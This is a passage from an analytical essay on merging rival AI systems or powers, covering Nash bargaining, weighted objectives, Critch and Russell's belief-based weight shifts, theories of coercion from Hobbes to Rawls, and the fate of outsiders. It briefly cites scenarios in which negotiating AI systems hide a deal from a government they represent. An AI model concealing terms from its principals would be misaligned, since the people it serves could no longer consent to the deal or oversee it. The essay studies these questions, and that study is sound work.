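So B should ask for a guaranteed share, not just a weight. The parties could write a share of resource 2 into the successor's objective, but a joint enforcer can provide a guaranteed share more simply. It could give A 80% of each resource and B 20%, which are worth 3.2 to A and 0.8 to B, the same as their fallbacks, and then let them trade. If B swaps its fifth of resource 1 for a third of resource 2, A ends up with 3.47 and B with 1.6. Other swaps would also benefit both, but the Nash solution picks this one.

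The strength of each party's guarantee depends on what it could expect without a deal. In this example, once A's chance of winning a war exceeds 62.5%, the Nash solution gives B twice what it would expect from fighting. If A's chance of winning is 99%, B gets 0.08 units. This is more than B would keep after a takeover, but the difference might be negligible.

B also has a reason to bluff. If it could persuade A that B's chance of winning was 30% rather than 20%, B's share would rise from 1.6 units to 2.4. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that both parties fully know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. He also assumed that neither could affect the other without its consent, which fits poorly with two powers considering war. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases in which the parties can make threats.

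### One interchangeable resource

The two-resource example is kind to mergers because A and B are good at using different things. Suppose instead that they have 100 units of material, and that each unit makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack. Writing p for paperclips and t for thumbtacks, a successor with 60–40 weights maximises

0.6p + 0.4t

Taken literally as a weighted sum of linear goals, Alexander's 60–40 merger would give the thumbtack AI nothing. Each unit adds 0.6 to the combined objective as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack, so a successor with 100 units makes 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks. It would do the same with weights of 51 and 49.

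A different formula gives the split that he presumably had in mind:

p^0.6 · t^0.4

This product is zero if the successor neglects either goal, and it is largest at 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. The ordinary Nash solution can give the same split. If each side would lose 10 units in a war, as in the arithmetic about why rivals fight, their fallbacks without an agreement are 50 and 30. An agreement saves 20 units in total, and sharing these equally gives them 60 and 40.

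Harsanyi's theorem shows the problem with programming the successor simply to maximise the product: it could refuse a project that both parties prefer. Suppose the successor could use all its material on a risky project that has an even chance of producing either 130 paperclips and no thumbtacks or 130 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Each party expects 65 units of what it wants, so both prefer the project to a guaranteed 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. The successor would refuse the project because the product is zero under either outcome.

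*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a weighted sum mainly on the grounds that an AI with any other objective can end up making a choice that everyone thinks is worse. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The post treats this as decisive, but one commenter replied that a weighted sum has a failure of its own and that nobody had shown which failure was worse. For a merger, the commenter seems to be right, because the thumbtack AI would lose much less from an occasional missed opportunity than from a world with no thumbtacks.

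The rivals can avoid some of the dilemma by using the product only while they negotiate. They would calculate it from what each side expects at the time of signing, choose the bargain with the highest product, and then build a successor that carries out that bargain. Used this way, the product does not rule out the risky project, since 65 and 65 is better for both sides than 60 and 40.

The outcome also depends heavily on whether the goals are linear. Suppose each party cares less about each additional unit, so that its utility is the square root of its output. A successor with 60–40 weights would then make about 69 paperclips and 31 thumbtacks, and even with weights of 80 and 20 it would make about 6 thumbtacks. If the parties' utilities are logarithmic, so that each doubling of output is worth the same to them, the weighted sum is highest at exactly the 60–40 split, because maximising it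 is then the same as maximising the product.

A weight therefore protects a party that is easily satisfied much better than one that always wants more. Many human goals are easily satisfied. A population that wants to live well on Earth has little use for additional galaxies, so a successor that gives it even a small weight would probably need few resources to meet its wants. This helps only if the successor doesn't value its other goal more than the people living on Earth value Earth.

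### Goals that cannot be shared

In the discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a commenter considers two agents who, unlike the parties discussed so far, gain nothing from getting half of what they want. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. No division of the universe satisfies both, since they can't both have 90%.

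The agents could toss a coin, which would give each a 50% chance of getting its way, much better than 30%. But an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because it values the toss at their average. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would be indifferent between a universe of paperclips, a universe of staples and a coin toss between them. With any other weights, it would pick the goal with more weight. So the agents have to toss the coin first and then build whichever successor it selects.

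The commenter found the coin toss unsatisfying because the successor wouldn't embody what the two agents jointly wanted. It would be an ordinary paperclip or staple maximiser chosen by a fair procedure. For the loser, the world after the toss looks just like the world after a takeover. The merger did benefit the loser by giving it better odds and sparing both sides the war, but that benefit is entirely in the past once the coin has landed.

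In the two-resource example, a lottery can also replace dividing a resource. Suppose resource 2 can't be divided, perhaps because it is a holy city. When A's chance of winning is 0.8, the Nash solution would give B a 53% chance of getting all of resource 2, which is again worth 1.6 units on average. B might accept the lottery, but it would no longer be guaranteed a share. Nash himself allowed that a fair bargain might leave it to chance which side benefits.

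Even lotteries cannot accommodate some goals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list continuity among the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, it says that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then a gamble between the first and the third is better than the second, provided the chance of the third is small enough. A state might violate this axiom by refusing even a tiny risk that its religion will be banned, whatever it gets in return. No ordinary utility function describes such a state's preferences. The function would have to assign the ban a value of minus infinity, and giving that function even a tiny weight in the combined objective would override everything the other party wanted.

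The practical way to accommodate such a goal is to give the merged system a fixed prohibition that it must obey before it maximises anything. Both parties can have such prohibitions as long as the prohibitions don't conflict. If one party can't tolerate a practice and the other can't tolerate a ban on it, they might allow it in one territory and forbid it in another. But a party that objects to the practice everywhere has no reason to accept this, and could merge only if the other side gave way.

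### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem produces fixed weights only if the parties have the same beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch studied parties whose beliefs differ. His main case is two nations deciding whether to share one extremely powerful AI or race to build two, and he wanted to make sharing attractive enough for them to choose. He found that under an efficient bargain, one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for the other, the AI shifts weight over time towards whichever party better predicts what the AI observes.

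*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will hand out a cake Alice and Bob haven't seen yet. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27 (90% of 30), so both prefer to bet on the colour.

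No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake, and if it is higher or lower, the robot gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour. (At exactly one third or two thirds the robot is indifferent between two options, but Critch and Russell show that this doesn't help.)

The proof treats the weights as probabilities, as if a coin toss decided whether the world works as Alice believes and only her goals matter, or works as Bob believes and only his goals matter. An efficient policy for both is the best policy for a single agent who doesn't know how the coin landed. As this agent observes more, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the weights change in the same way. The robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, then rescales the weights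 to add up to 1.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If the event occurs, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. If it doesn't occur, the rescaled weights are 0.125 and 0.875. Both parties sign because each expects, by its own forecast, that its weight will rise to about 0.69 on average, though they can't both be right.

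Suppose the successor divides the two resources after two independent events of this kind. If both occur, A's weight rises to 0.75 and then to 0.9, enough for A to get both resources. If only one occurs, A's weight is 0.3 and each party gets 3 units. If neither occurs, B gets everything. A expects 3.78 units and B expects 3.22, whereas fixed equal weights would give each of them 3. B therefore has good reason to agree, even though it gets nothing if both events occur.

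The effect should trouble anyone who hopes a merger will preserve both parties' values. B can start with an equal weight, negotiate well, deal with an honest partner and still lose its whole share because it was wrong about two facts that had nothing to do with its values. Critch and Russell note that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets. After a fusion, B no longer exists as a separate party that could object, but under a joint enforcer it does, and it would have good reason to want the deal undone.

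The parties would probably bet less than the theorem suggests. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic if one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't, because the second should then learn from the first. Two AI systems that shared their evidence might come to agree on most forecasts, and their weights in the combined objective would then hardly change. Governments that distrust each other's intelligence reports are more likely to keep disagreeing.

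Whether a merged system should honour such bets is also debatable. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that individuals have authority over their tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. Alice and Bob agree on the cake policy only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. They could instead tell the robot to use its own forecasts for both of them, which would keep the weights fixed, but they would have to trust those forecasts before signing. Or they could allow the bets but guarantee each party a minimum share. That would make the bargain less efficient by their own beliefs, but a party that wants its values to survive should probably accept that loss of efficiency.

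Critch points out that a policy that serves the first player and ignores the second is also efficient, though no two nations would agree to it. Besides being efficient, the bargain has to leave each party at least as well off as its fallback would.

### Parties without utility functions

This mathematics assumes that A and B have utility functions, but real rivals may not. A state is made up of ministries, parties and voters who want different things. Suppose a third of a government ranks space first, welfare second and weapons third, another third ranks welfare first, weapons second and space third, and the rest rank weapons first, space second and welfare third. A majority then prefers space to welfare, welfare to weapons, and weapons to space. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give space both a higher and a lower value than weapons.

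A large neural network isn't built around a utility function either. It may act as though it has goals in some situations but not in others, and what it pursues may depend on the wording of a request. If it does contain something like a utility function, that function may be too entangled with the rest of the network to extract and add to another one. Two developers who wanted to merge such systems would more likely train a new model on instructions and examples from both sides. They could take 60% of the training material from A, but would have no reason to expect the model to give A's goals a weight of 0.6 in any decision.

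Defenders of the formal approach can say that it describes an ideal. A commenter under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* sees no way to combine people's preferences without assuming that they have coherent underlying preferences, which their actual decisions reflect imperfectly. This assumption may be fair, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever works out what the coherent preferences are. If A's engineers decide what B's government "really" wants, B could lose more from that decision than from the bargaining over weights. Critch expects that the machine would have to learn the parties' goals and beliefs, and he warns that the parties might misreport both to get a better deal.

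The objection is much more damaging to fusion than to a joint enforcer. A fusion needs an account of what each party wants that is complete enough to guide a successor through situations nobody foresaw. An enforcer can work with terms the parties can state and check, such as who controls which territory, how much computing power each may have and what they may not do to each other. The three systems in the 2026 scenario divide space without telling the enforcer what they plan to do with it, so each can remain inconsistent within its own share.

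## Whether consent separates a merger from a conquest

Each party's share of a merger has depended so far on what it could expect from a war. A critic can turn this into an argument that the parties' consent makes little difference:

1. Each side's share follows its chance of winning a war.
2. An agreement made to avoid a war is an agreement under threat.
3. An agreement under threat does not make the resulting order legitimate, meaning that it gives the new authority no right to rule and its subjects no duty to obey.
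4. So a merger is a conquest without the fighting.

### Shares and the power to do harm

The claim about shares is only roughly right, because shares also depend on how much each side can hurt the other. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100, A and B have fallbacks of 50 and 30, and an equal split of the savings from peace gives them 60 and 40. If B builds a weapon that would not help it win but would reduce A's payoff from war by another 20 units, A's fallback drops to 30 while B's stays at 30. Peace now saves 40 units instead of 20, and an equal split of the savings gives each side 50, so B gains 10 units without using the weapon.

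Some advocates of AI mergers accept this consequence. If the paperclip AI had a button that would destroy half of everything its rival values, they expect the merged system to put more weight on paperclips. This gives every party a reason to acquire such a button before the talks. Suppose that A can build the same kind of weapon to use against B, and that each weapon costs its builder 5 units:

| Who builds the weapon | A gets | B gets |
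|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 |
| Only B | 50 | 45 |
| Only A | 65 | 30 |
| Both | 55 | 35 |

Each side does better by building weapons, whatever the other does. If both build them, they end up with the original split minus the cost of the weapons, and a war would now destroy 60 units rather than 20.

A defender of mergers can reply that if each side knows what weapons the other could build, they can allow for them in the negotiations and save the expense of building them. But this works only if each side can prove its abilities and neither has started building before the talks begin. Powers that expect to negotiate a merger in a few years have good reason to start building now, because a finished weapon proves their abilities better than a plan does.

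The parties might instead agree to ignore any harm that a side would inflict only to extract concessions. B's threat to fight for the prize would still count, because B would want the prize even if it could not influence A. The parties would ignore B's threat to use its extra weapon as extortion, because B gains nothing from using it. The two kinds of threat are hard to tell apart in practice, since the same missile can be used to win a war or to punish a refusal.

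A different approach assumes that extortion will happen and tries to make it less destructive. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who has delegated some decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. This is a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what Bob himself cares about. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and if she carries out that threat after the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

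The researchers tested several ways of giving language-model agents such a goal, using 101 scenarios in which an agent could give in or refuse. Further training and a three-step procedure both worked much better than simply instructing the agent. In the three-step procedure, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and answers the translation in a fresh context. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so this is an early demonstration.

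However, Alice is still just as likely to drive Bob out of the market. If two powers gave their negotiating systems surrogate goals, they might lose less when talks broke down, but any merger they signed would reflect extortion as much as before.

### When a proposal is a threat

Whether an agreement to avoid war is made under threat depends on what we compare it with. In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline against which to measure better and worse. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article started the modern debate, distinguished two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the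 slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick thought we should use the baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

Suppose A proposes a merger and will attack if B refuses. If everyone expected A to attack anyway, by the first baseline A is making B an offer. But A ought to leave B alone, and B would prefer that, so on Nozick's account A is threatening B, and the critic is right about this case.

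Not every hard bargain is like this. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline, according to a course handout also titled *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but he is only making a poorer offer. In the same way, a power whose AI research has gone well might, without threatening anybody, ask for a larger share than it would have accepted last year.

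The weaker AI system may have no real choice about a merger even if it faces no threat. Suppose system A has no plan to attack system B but will soon be so far ahead that B will depend on its goodwill, and A offers B a small share in a joint system. David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it is keeping the other from something better, like an employer who offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from finding another. A would fit this description if it had sabotaged B's laboratories. Joel Feinberg held that an offer can coerce even if the person making it did nothing to cause the other's plight, as long as refusing would have unacceptable consequences. On Feinberg's view, a merger between very unequal powers is probably coercive even if the stronger one has done nothing wrong.

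Alan Wertheimer's theory is more useful for deciding whose consent counts. He held that a person acts under coercion only if the proposal is wrongful and the person is morally entitled to give in to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed that several baselines can be useful, but thought a moral one is needed to decide when coercion is wrongful and when it changes the victim's responsibility. In a merger where both parties are afraid, his theory treats their fears differently. If A planned an unprovoked attack, B's fear of it undermines B's consent. A may also have settled for 60% because it feared B's resistance, but B had a right to resist, so that fear doesn't undermine A's consent.

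In an AI race, it may be unclear who the aggressor is. In the example of a shift in power, B attacks A although A has done nothing except grow stronger. B's fear is reasonable, but by ordinary standards its attack is wrong. If A's project were likely to kill everyone, a threat from B would be more like a police officer's threat to shoot unless a suspect drops his gun. Kiener uses the officer to show how theories of coercion differ. Some philosophers call the threat coercive but legitimate, while others say that a legitimate threat is not coercive. On either view, the fact that a merger began with a threat does not show that anyone did wrong.

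A party may also want an enforcer that can restrain it. In the same example, A would prefer a permanent 60–40 division to an immediate war but can't convince B that it will keep to the division. An enforcer that could restrain A would solve A's problem as well as B's. The *Notes to Coercion* describe a similar reason for wanting to be subject to the criminal law, since other people will then be less wary of dealing with you. A still agrees partly because B might attack, but A also gains the ability to make a promise that B can believe, which nobody gains by surrendering to a robber.

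### Hobbes, Locke and Hume on promises made from fear

Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the critic's claim that agreement under threat confers no legitimacy. In the chapter *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a promise made out of fear is binding where no common government exists. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom owes it, because he has received his life in return. A weaker prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it unless a new and just cause for fear arises.

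Hobbes applied this to government in a later chapter, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*. People who choose a sovereign do so because they fear one another, while people who submit to a conqueror fear the conqueror. Hobbes saw no other difference between the two cases and gave both sovereigns the same rights. He argued that if fear made agreements void, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey. He did not think victory alone gave a conqueror the right to rule. A captive in chains owes his captor nothing and may justly kill him, but one who has promised obedience in exchange for his life and bodily liberty must keep his word.

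Two roughly equal rivals who built a joint enforcer would be close to Hobbes's first case, because they would fear each other rather than the enforcer. A merger in which a much stronger power dictated the terms would be closer to his second. Hobbes could therefore accept the critic's comparison between merger and conquest but draw the opposite conclusion, that both can produce a rightful sovereign.

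Hobbes did set a limit on consent, arguing that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed, because people make promises to gain some good for themselves and this promise would bring them none. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could agree to be replaced, because its successor will make them. A human population could agree to hand over its weapons, but by Hobbes's reasoning it would keep the right to resist if the merged system tried to kill it.

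The critic can find better support in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that a robber who forces a homeowner to sign away his property at knifepoint gains no title to it, and that a conqueror in an unjust war gains none either, whatever his rank or the size of his following. Extorted promises, he wrote, "bind not at all", although the victim agreed to them. He held that even the winner of a just war gains no right to rule those who took no part in the fighting, or the fighters' children.

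Locke's example has one robber and one victim, but in a merger each party may have threatened the other. If A threatened an unjust attack and B threatened only to defend itself, B's promise is void but A's is not. If both made unjust threats, neither owes the other anything under the agreement.

Locke's rule would also make peace hard to reach if it covered every threat. A losing side could not offer a surrender worth accepting, so the winner would have a reason to fight on. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force only if that threat or force violated the principles of the United Nations Charter, which leaves room for treaties that end a lawful war. An AI enforcer would hold the parties to their bargain whether or not it was morally binding. Its moral force would matter most to people who later wanted to change it. Locke held that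 the descendants of a conquered people may throw off the rule imposed on them until they freely accept a government.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), thought arguments like Locke's required too much. Almost every government on record, he wrote, began in conquest or usurpation, without any pretence of fair consent. He called consent the best and most sacred foundation a government could have, but said it had very seldom existed. In his view, people have a duty to obey because society could not survive otherwise. He added that promises bind us for the same reason, so we gain nothing by tracing obedience back to a promise.

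If Hume is right, almost every government in history fails the critic's standard, and a merged order that began under threat does no worse than most. Its claim to obedience would have to depend on whether people need it. That need is harder to show for a merged order than for an ordinary state, because society may need governments without needing a single authority over all of them. Defenders of a merger would therefore have to show that the likely alternative was a ruinous war rather than a tolerable partition.

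Hume also observed that subjects gradually come to regard a usurper's family as their lawful rulers. Such acceptance would be weak evidence in favour of a merged order, since people may get used to any power they cannot resist. Staying under that order would not show consent either. Hume compared this argument to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying, when he would drown if he left. A poor peasant who knew no foreign language could hardly leave his country, and under a worldwide order nobody would have anywhere else to go.

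### Who has to agree

Hume wrote that even a people that acquires a foreign ruler peacefully, through a royal marriage or a will, has been disposed of "like a dowry or a legacy". A merger that two leaders negotiated in private would fit that description. He was only slightly more impressed by England's revolution of 1688, in which a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million, and that revolution changed only the succession to the throne. A merger could change more, by handing over control of a country's armed forces and its most capable AI systems.

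Locke allowed people to consent through representatives, so a merger could require a vote in each country's legislature. For such a vote to mean much, legislators would have to see the real terms and vote before the new chips were in place, while they could still refuse. Ratification would show that the leaders had authority to make the deal, but it would not remove the threat. A parliament that votes while the other side's missiles stand ready has the same reason to say yes as the president who signed, and so do the voters in a referendum.

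When AI systems do the bargaining, the people they represent may not know what the systems have agreed to. Both *AI 2027* and its 2026 variation include a deal that AI systems hide from Beijing. The systems' consent counts only for themselves. In one way China is worse off than a conquered country, because a government that surrenders knows it has lost. In the 2026 variation, the few American officials who know the private terms can consent to them, but a legislature or public that doesn't know the terms cannot.

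An honest AI negotiator would not remove the difficulty entirely. If the terms were too complicated for any human to assess, legislators would have to rely on their own system's explanation, and their consent would be worth only as much as their evidence that the system was honest.

Surrogate goals would be hard to combine with ratification, even for an honest system. They protect Bob only if Alice believes that his agent cares about burnt money as much as about hostile advertisements. If Bob had to approve each concession, he would not leave the market just to stop Alice from burning her own money, so she would go back to threatening him with advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that an agent might reason the same way if it knew that no real harm would follow, and their three-step procedure keeps this knowledge out of the final decision. To get this protection, a legislature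 would have to approve the policy in advance and give up the veto over the resulting deal that ratification is supposed to provide.

### What a merger changes even under threat

The critic's phrase "without the fighting" understates how much better a merger could be than a war. It could spare millions of people who would otherwise die, and a well-designed merger leaves both sides better off than they would be without a deal. These benefits may be reason enough to prefer a merger. But they do not show that anyone agreed freely, because a traveller who gives a robber his purse is also better off than if he had refused and been shot.

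A merger can also protect the weaker side after it has disarmed, which a surrender usually cannot. Locke insisted that a conqueror must honour what he has granted, and thought it ridiculous to give someone land for ever while keeping the right to take it back tomorrow. But a conquered people had no court on earth that could hold the conqueror to his word. A joint enforcer could hold the stronger side to its word, if the parties had built it correctly. This too is a difference in outcome, although it gives the weaker side a better reason to sign.

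Whether a merger is more legitimate than a surrender depends largely on what would have happened if one side had refused. If the rivals would otherwise have coexisted in a stable partition, their signatures are good evidence that both preferred the merger to an acceptable peace. The signatures show only that both preferred the merger to war if refusing would have brought an attack. Most arguments for merging AI systems assume that the alternative is war, which is the case where consent is the weakest evidence of legitimacy. Ratification would still be worth having in that case because it would stop leaders or AI systems from trading away a country in secret.

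To make their consent more meaningful, rivals could first agree on a truce that would hold whether or not they merged. Each legislature could then reject the merger without starting a war. But such a truce has the same commitment problem as any treaty, and rivals who could rely on it would have much less need to merge.

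## Parties with nothing to bargain with

Two rivals could agree to a merger that governs billions of people who never agreed to it. Those people get no share under Nash's bargaining theory, because it divides only what the parties gain by agreeing. Suppose the earlier example, with a prize worth 100 and fallbacks of 50 for A and 30 for B, also includes a party D that can neither help nor hurt anyone. If A and B settle, they save the 20 units that a war would destroy, whether or not D agrees. Anything they gave D would come out of those 20 units, and they would get nothing in return.

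If D could veto any deal, the Nash solution would split the 20 units equally among all three parties, and D would get 6.7. But A and B decide who takes part in the negotiation, and each would lose 3.3 units by inviting D.

### The outsiders

Most states have no frontier AI (systems close to the most capable in existence), but some have other things the leading states want. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Britain and France have nuclear weapons. Such states can bargain while the rivals still need chips and allies, but they could lose that power within a few years if a merged system no longer needed what they offer. Plans for an agreement already tend to put two states at the centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes that the United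 States and China lead a group of states that limits the size of AI training runs.

A minority inside one of the merging states adds to the state's strength, and so to its share, through work, taxes and military service, but the government decides how to use that share. The minority can still vote, strike or refuse to serve, but these options become less effective as AI systems take over the work and the fighting.

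Animals and people not yet born can never bargain. They can have representatives, but they can't reward a good one or dismiss a bad one.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that might have experiences, could take part in the negotiation or be left out of it. In *AI 2027* and its 2026 variation, AI systems are the most successful negotiators. But a merged order might also run vast numbers of conscious programs that control nothing, and the AI systems that negotiate would not necessarily sympathise with them just because both are software. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a program has experiences, which makes such minds easy to ignore.

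### Three powers and a fourth

Strong parties can also be left out. Suppose A, B and C have 45, 35 and 20 units of strength, and any group with more than half the total can impose its terms and take a prize worth 100. No party can win alone, but any two can defeat the third.

If A and B agree to split the prize 60–40, C has nothing, so it can offer B 50 and keep 50. A then has nothing, so it can offer C 60 and keep 40. No division stops this bidding. In a stable division, every pair would have to receive at least the 100 units it could take by itself, which makes 300 for the three pairs. Each power belongs to two pairs, so that sum counts every share twice, and the shares would have to add up to 150, but there are only 100 units to divide. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core, and in this game the core is empty.

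Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, analysed how three players form coalitions when they can't make side payments. He found that if the core is empty, only a coalition of two can form.

In ordinary politics, this instability gives losers some protection, because the party left out this year can break up the winning pair next year. But if A and B merge irrevocably, B no longer exists as a separate party that C could tempt away, so C stays excluded for as long as the merged order lasts. All three powers therefore have a reason to hurry, because while one haggles over fair terms, the other two may merge.

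Fear of betrayal can also protect the third power. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) found in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* that under simple majority rule, coalitions of three can hold together while coalitions of two generally can't. If A and B eliminated C, A's 45 units would then be enough to eliminate B. B can foresee this, so it refuses to attack C. C refuses to join either of them for the same reason, so all three survive.

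This protection works only while nobody can make a binding promise. A merger would let A bind itself never to turn on B, so B could safely help A get rid of C. That would remove the commitment problem between A and B, which may have been C's best defence.

C would be safer if any two powers had to destroy part of the prize to exclude the third. If they had to destroy at least a third of it, they would have at most 66.7 units to share, which is no more than they would get together from an equal three-way split. That split would then be stable.

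D now joins the original game with no strength. The Shapley value, a common measure of bargaining power, is the average amount a party adds to what a group can win, taken over every order in which the parties might join. The three powers alone can join in six orders. In each, the second power to join completes a majority and adds the whole 100 units. Each power comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 33.3, and C's 20 units of strength give it as much bargaining power as A's 45. With D there are 24 orders, but D never turns a losing group into a winning one, so its value is zero.

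D's value would still be zero if it had 9 units of strength. With 11 units, D and A together could beat B and C, and D's value would jump to 16.7. B and C would fall to the same 16.7, while A would rise to 50. A little extra strength can therefore matter a great deal, but only if it lets a party tip the contest. (Even then, the Shapley value is an average and guarantees nothing. D could still be the one left out.)

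### Whether justice is a bargain

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a rational species that lived among humans but was too weak to resist them. He held that the laws of humanity would require us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we would have no duties of justice towards them.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that moral rules are constraints that rational people would accept because all of them gain if everyone complies. He adapted a condition from Locke that forbids people to improve their own position by worsening someone else's, so A could not bargain from gains it had made by an unprovoked attack. But this condition doesn't require anyone to help people who can offer nothing in return. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based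 on mutual advantage.

His partial answer for future people was that generations overlap, so each has to deal with the next, which has to deal with the one after. This answer is weaker if the founders of a merged order live comfortably on the work of machines, because they would need the cooperation of the young much less.

John Rawls rejected bargaining power as a basis for justice. "To each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice", he wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One of his examples, from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, involves a pianist and a trumpeter who disturb each other when they play at the same time. The trumpeter would rather both played than neither, while the pianist would prefer silence. That gives the trumpeter a credible threat, and Braithwaite's solution gave him 26 evenings to the pianist's 17. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability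 to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later version of the point from Rawls's *Justice as Fairness*, which rules out political power, wealth and native endowments as well as threats. Rawls held there that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that even Rawls's theory relied too much on the idea of a bargain. The people who make his imagined contract are roughly equal in power and ability and expect to gain from cooperating, so his theory has trouble with disabled people, foreigners and animals. She thought that contract theories confuse who designs a society's principles with whom the principles are for. The distinction applies to mergers too, because even if only two powers can build the enforcer and so write its instructions, it doesn't follow that the enforcer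 should serve only them.

Allen Buchanan made a different objection in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If only contributors have claims of justice, then who has those claims depends on which scheme of cooperation people choose, because the scheme affects who can contribute. Someone who can't read may be a full contributor in a farming village but unable to find work in a city of offices. The choice of scheme must therefore also be just. A merged order that automated most work and all fighting would make nearly everyone a non-contributor, and its founders could hardly use that as a reason to owe them nothing.

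*Justice through trust* (2005), an article on disability and the social contract, proposes basing the contract on trust rather than bargaining. This approach may suit a society whose members already live together, but it is less useful to rivals who don't trust each other enough to merge without inspecting each other's chips.

Gauthier's critics seem right that outsiders are owed something even if they have nothing to bargain with. An infant's claim not to be starved doesn't depend on what the infant can offer. But if the parties care only about their own advantage, Gauthier's theory is a good forecast of how they will treat outsiders, and a moral argument doesn't give them a reason to change their minds.

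### What goodwill would cost

Real parties may care a little about others, and a little could be enough to provide for the outsiders. Suppose the merged system controls a billion units of resources, and the outsiders need one unit to live well and have no use for more. The system measures the powers' satisfaction as the fraction of all resources they get, and the outsiders' as 1 if they have their unit and 0 if they don't. If the outsiders have a weight of *e* and the powers have a weight of 1 − *e*, giving the outsiders their unit adds *e* to the combined objective and subtracts (1 − *e*)/1,000,000,000. Any *e* above about one billionth is therefore enough.

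The calculation looks much worse for outsiders if the system has only ten units, perhaps because it hasn't yet left Earth. One unit is then a tenth of everything, and the outsiders need a weight of more than 1/11, or about 9%. Outsiders are in the most danger early on, when their land and energy make up a large part of what anyone can reach. A patient successor that expected to control a billion units later would still lose little by sparing them, unless doing so slowed its expansion.

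Vast resources help less if the outsiders' needs can grow without limit. Digital minds, for example, could copy themselves until no fixed share was enough. Giving the outsiders' interests a tiny weight is also useless when the powers value the thing that harms them. If meat accounts for 1% of everything A's people care about, a weight of one billionth on animals' interests won't stop them from farming animals, though it might if the successor could make equally good meat without animals.

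In practice, developers also can't train a system to give outsiders a weight of one billionth, and nobody could check that the resulting weight wasn't zero.

### Reserved places and the veil of ignorance

The parties could instead write protections for outsiders into the agreement. There are precedents within states. New Zealand has had reserved parliamentary seats for Māori since the 1860s, and Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001.

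A reserved seat on the council that directs an enforcer could be worthless. A representative with 9 votes alongside powers with 45, 35 and 20 would never change a majority decision, so its Shapley value is zero. A veto over a few listed harms, such as seizing an outsider's land, would protect outsiders better than a small vote on everything. The representative also has to answer to someone, and the parties would probably make the appointment. Israel's Commission for Future Generations lasted only about five years before parliament let it lapse. An enforcer could make such an office much harder to abolish, if the parties wanted that.

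Outsiders don't need a representative to be given weight in the combined objective, but somebody has to define what they want, and only the negotiating parties would be there to do it. This is fairly easy for animals, if the main aim is to spare them suffering, but much harder for people who will be born in 500 years.

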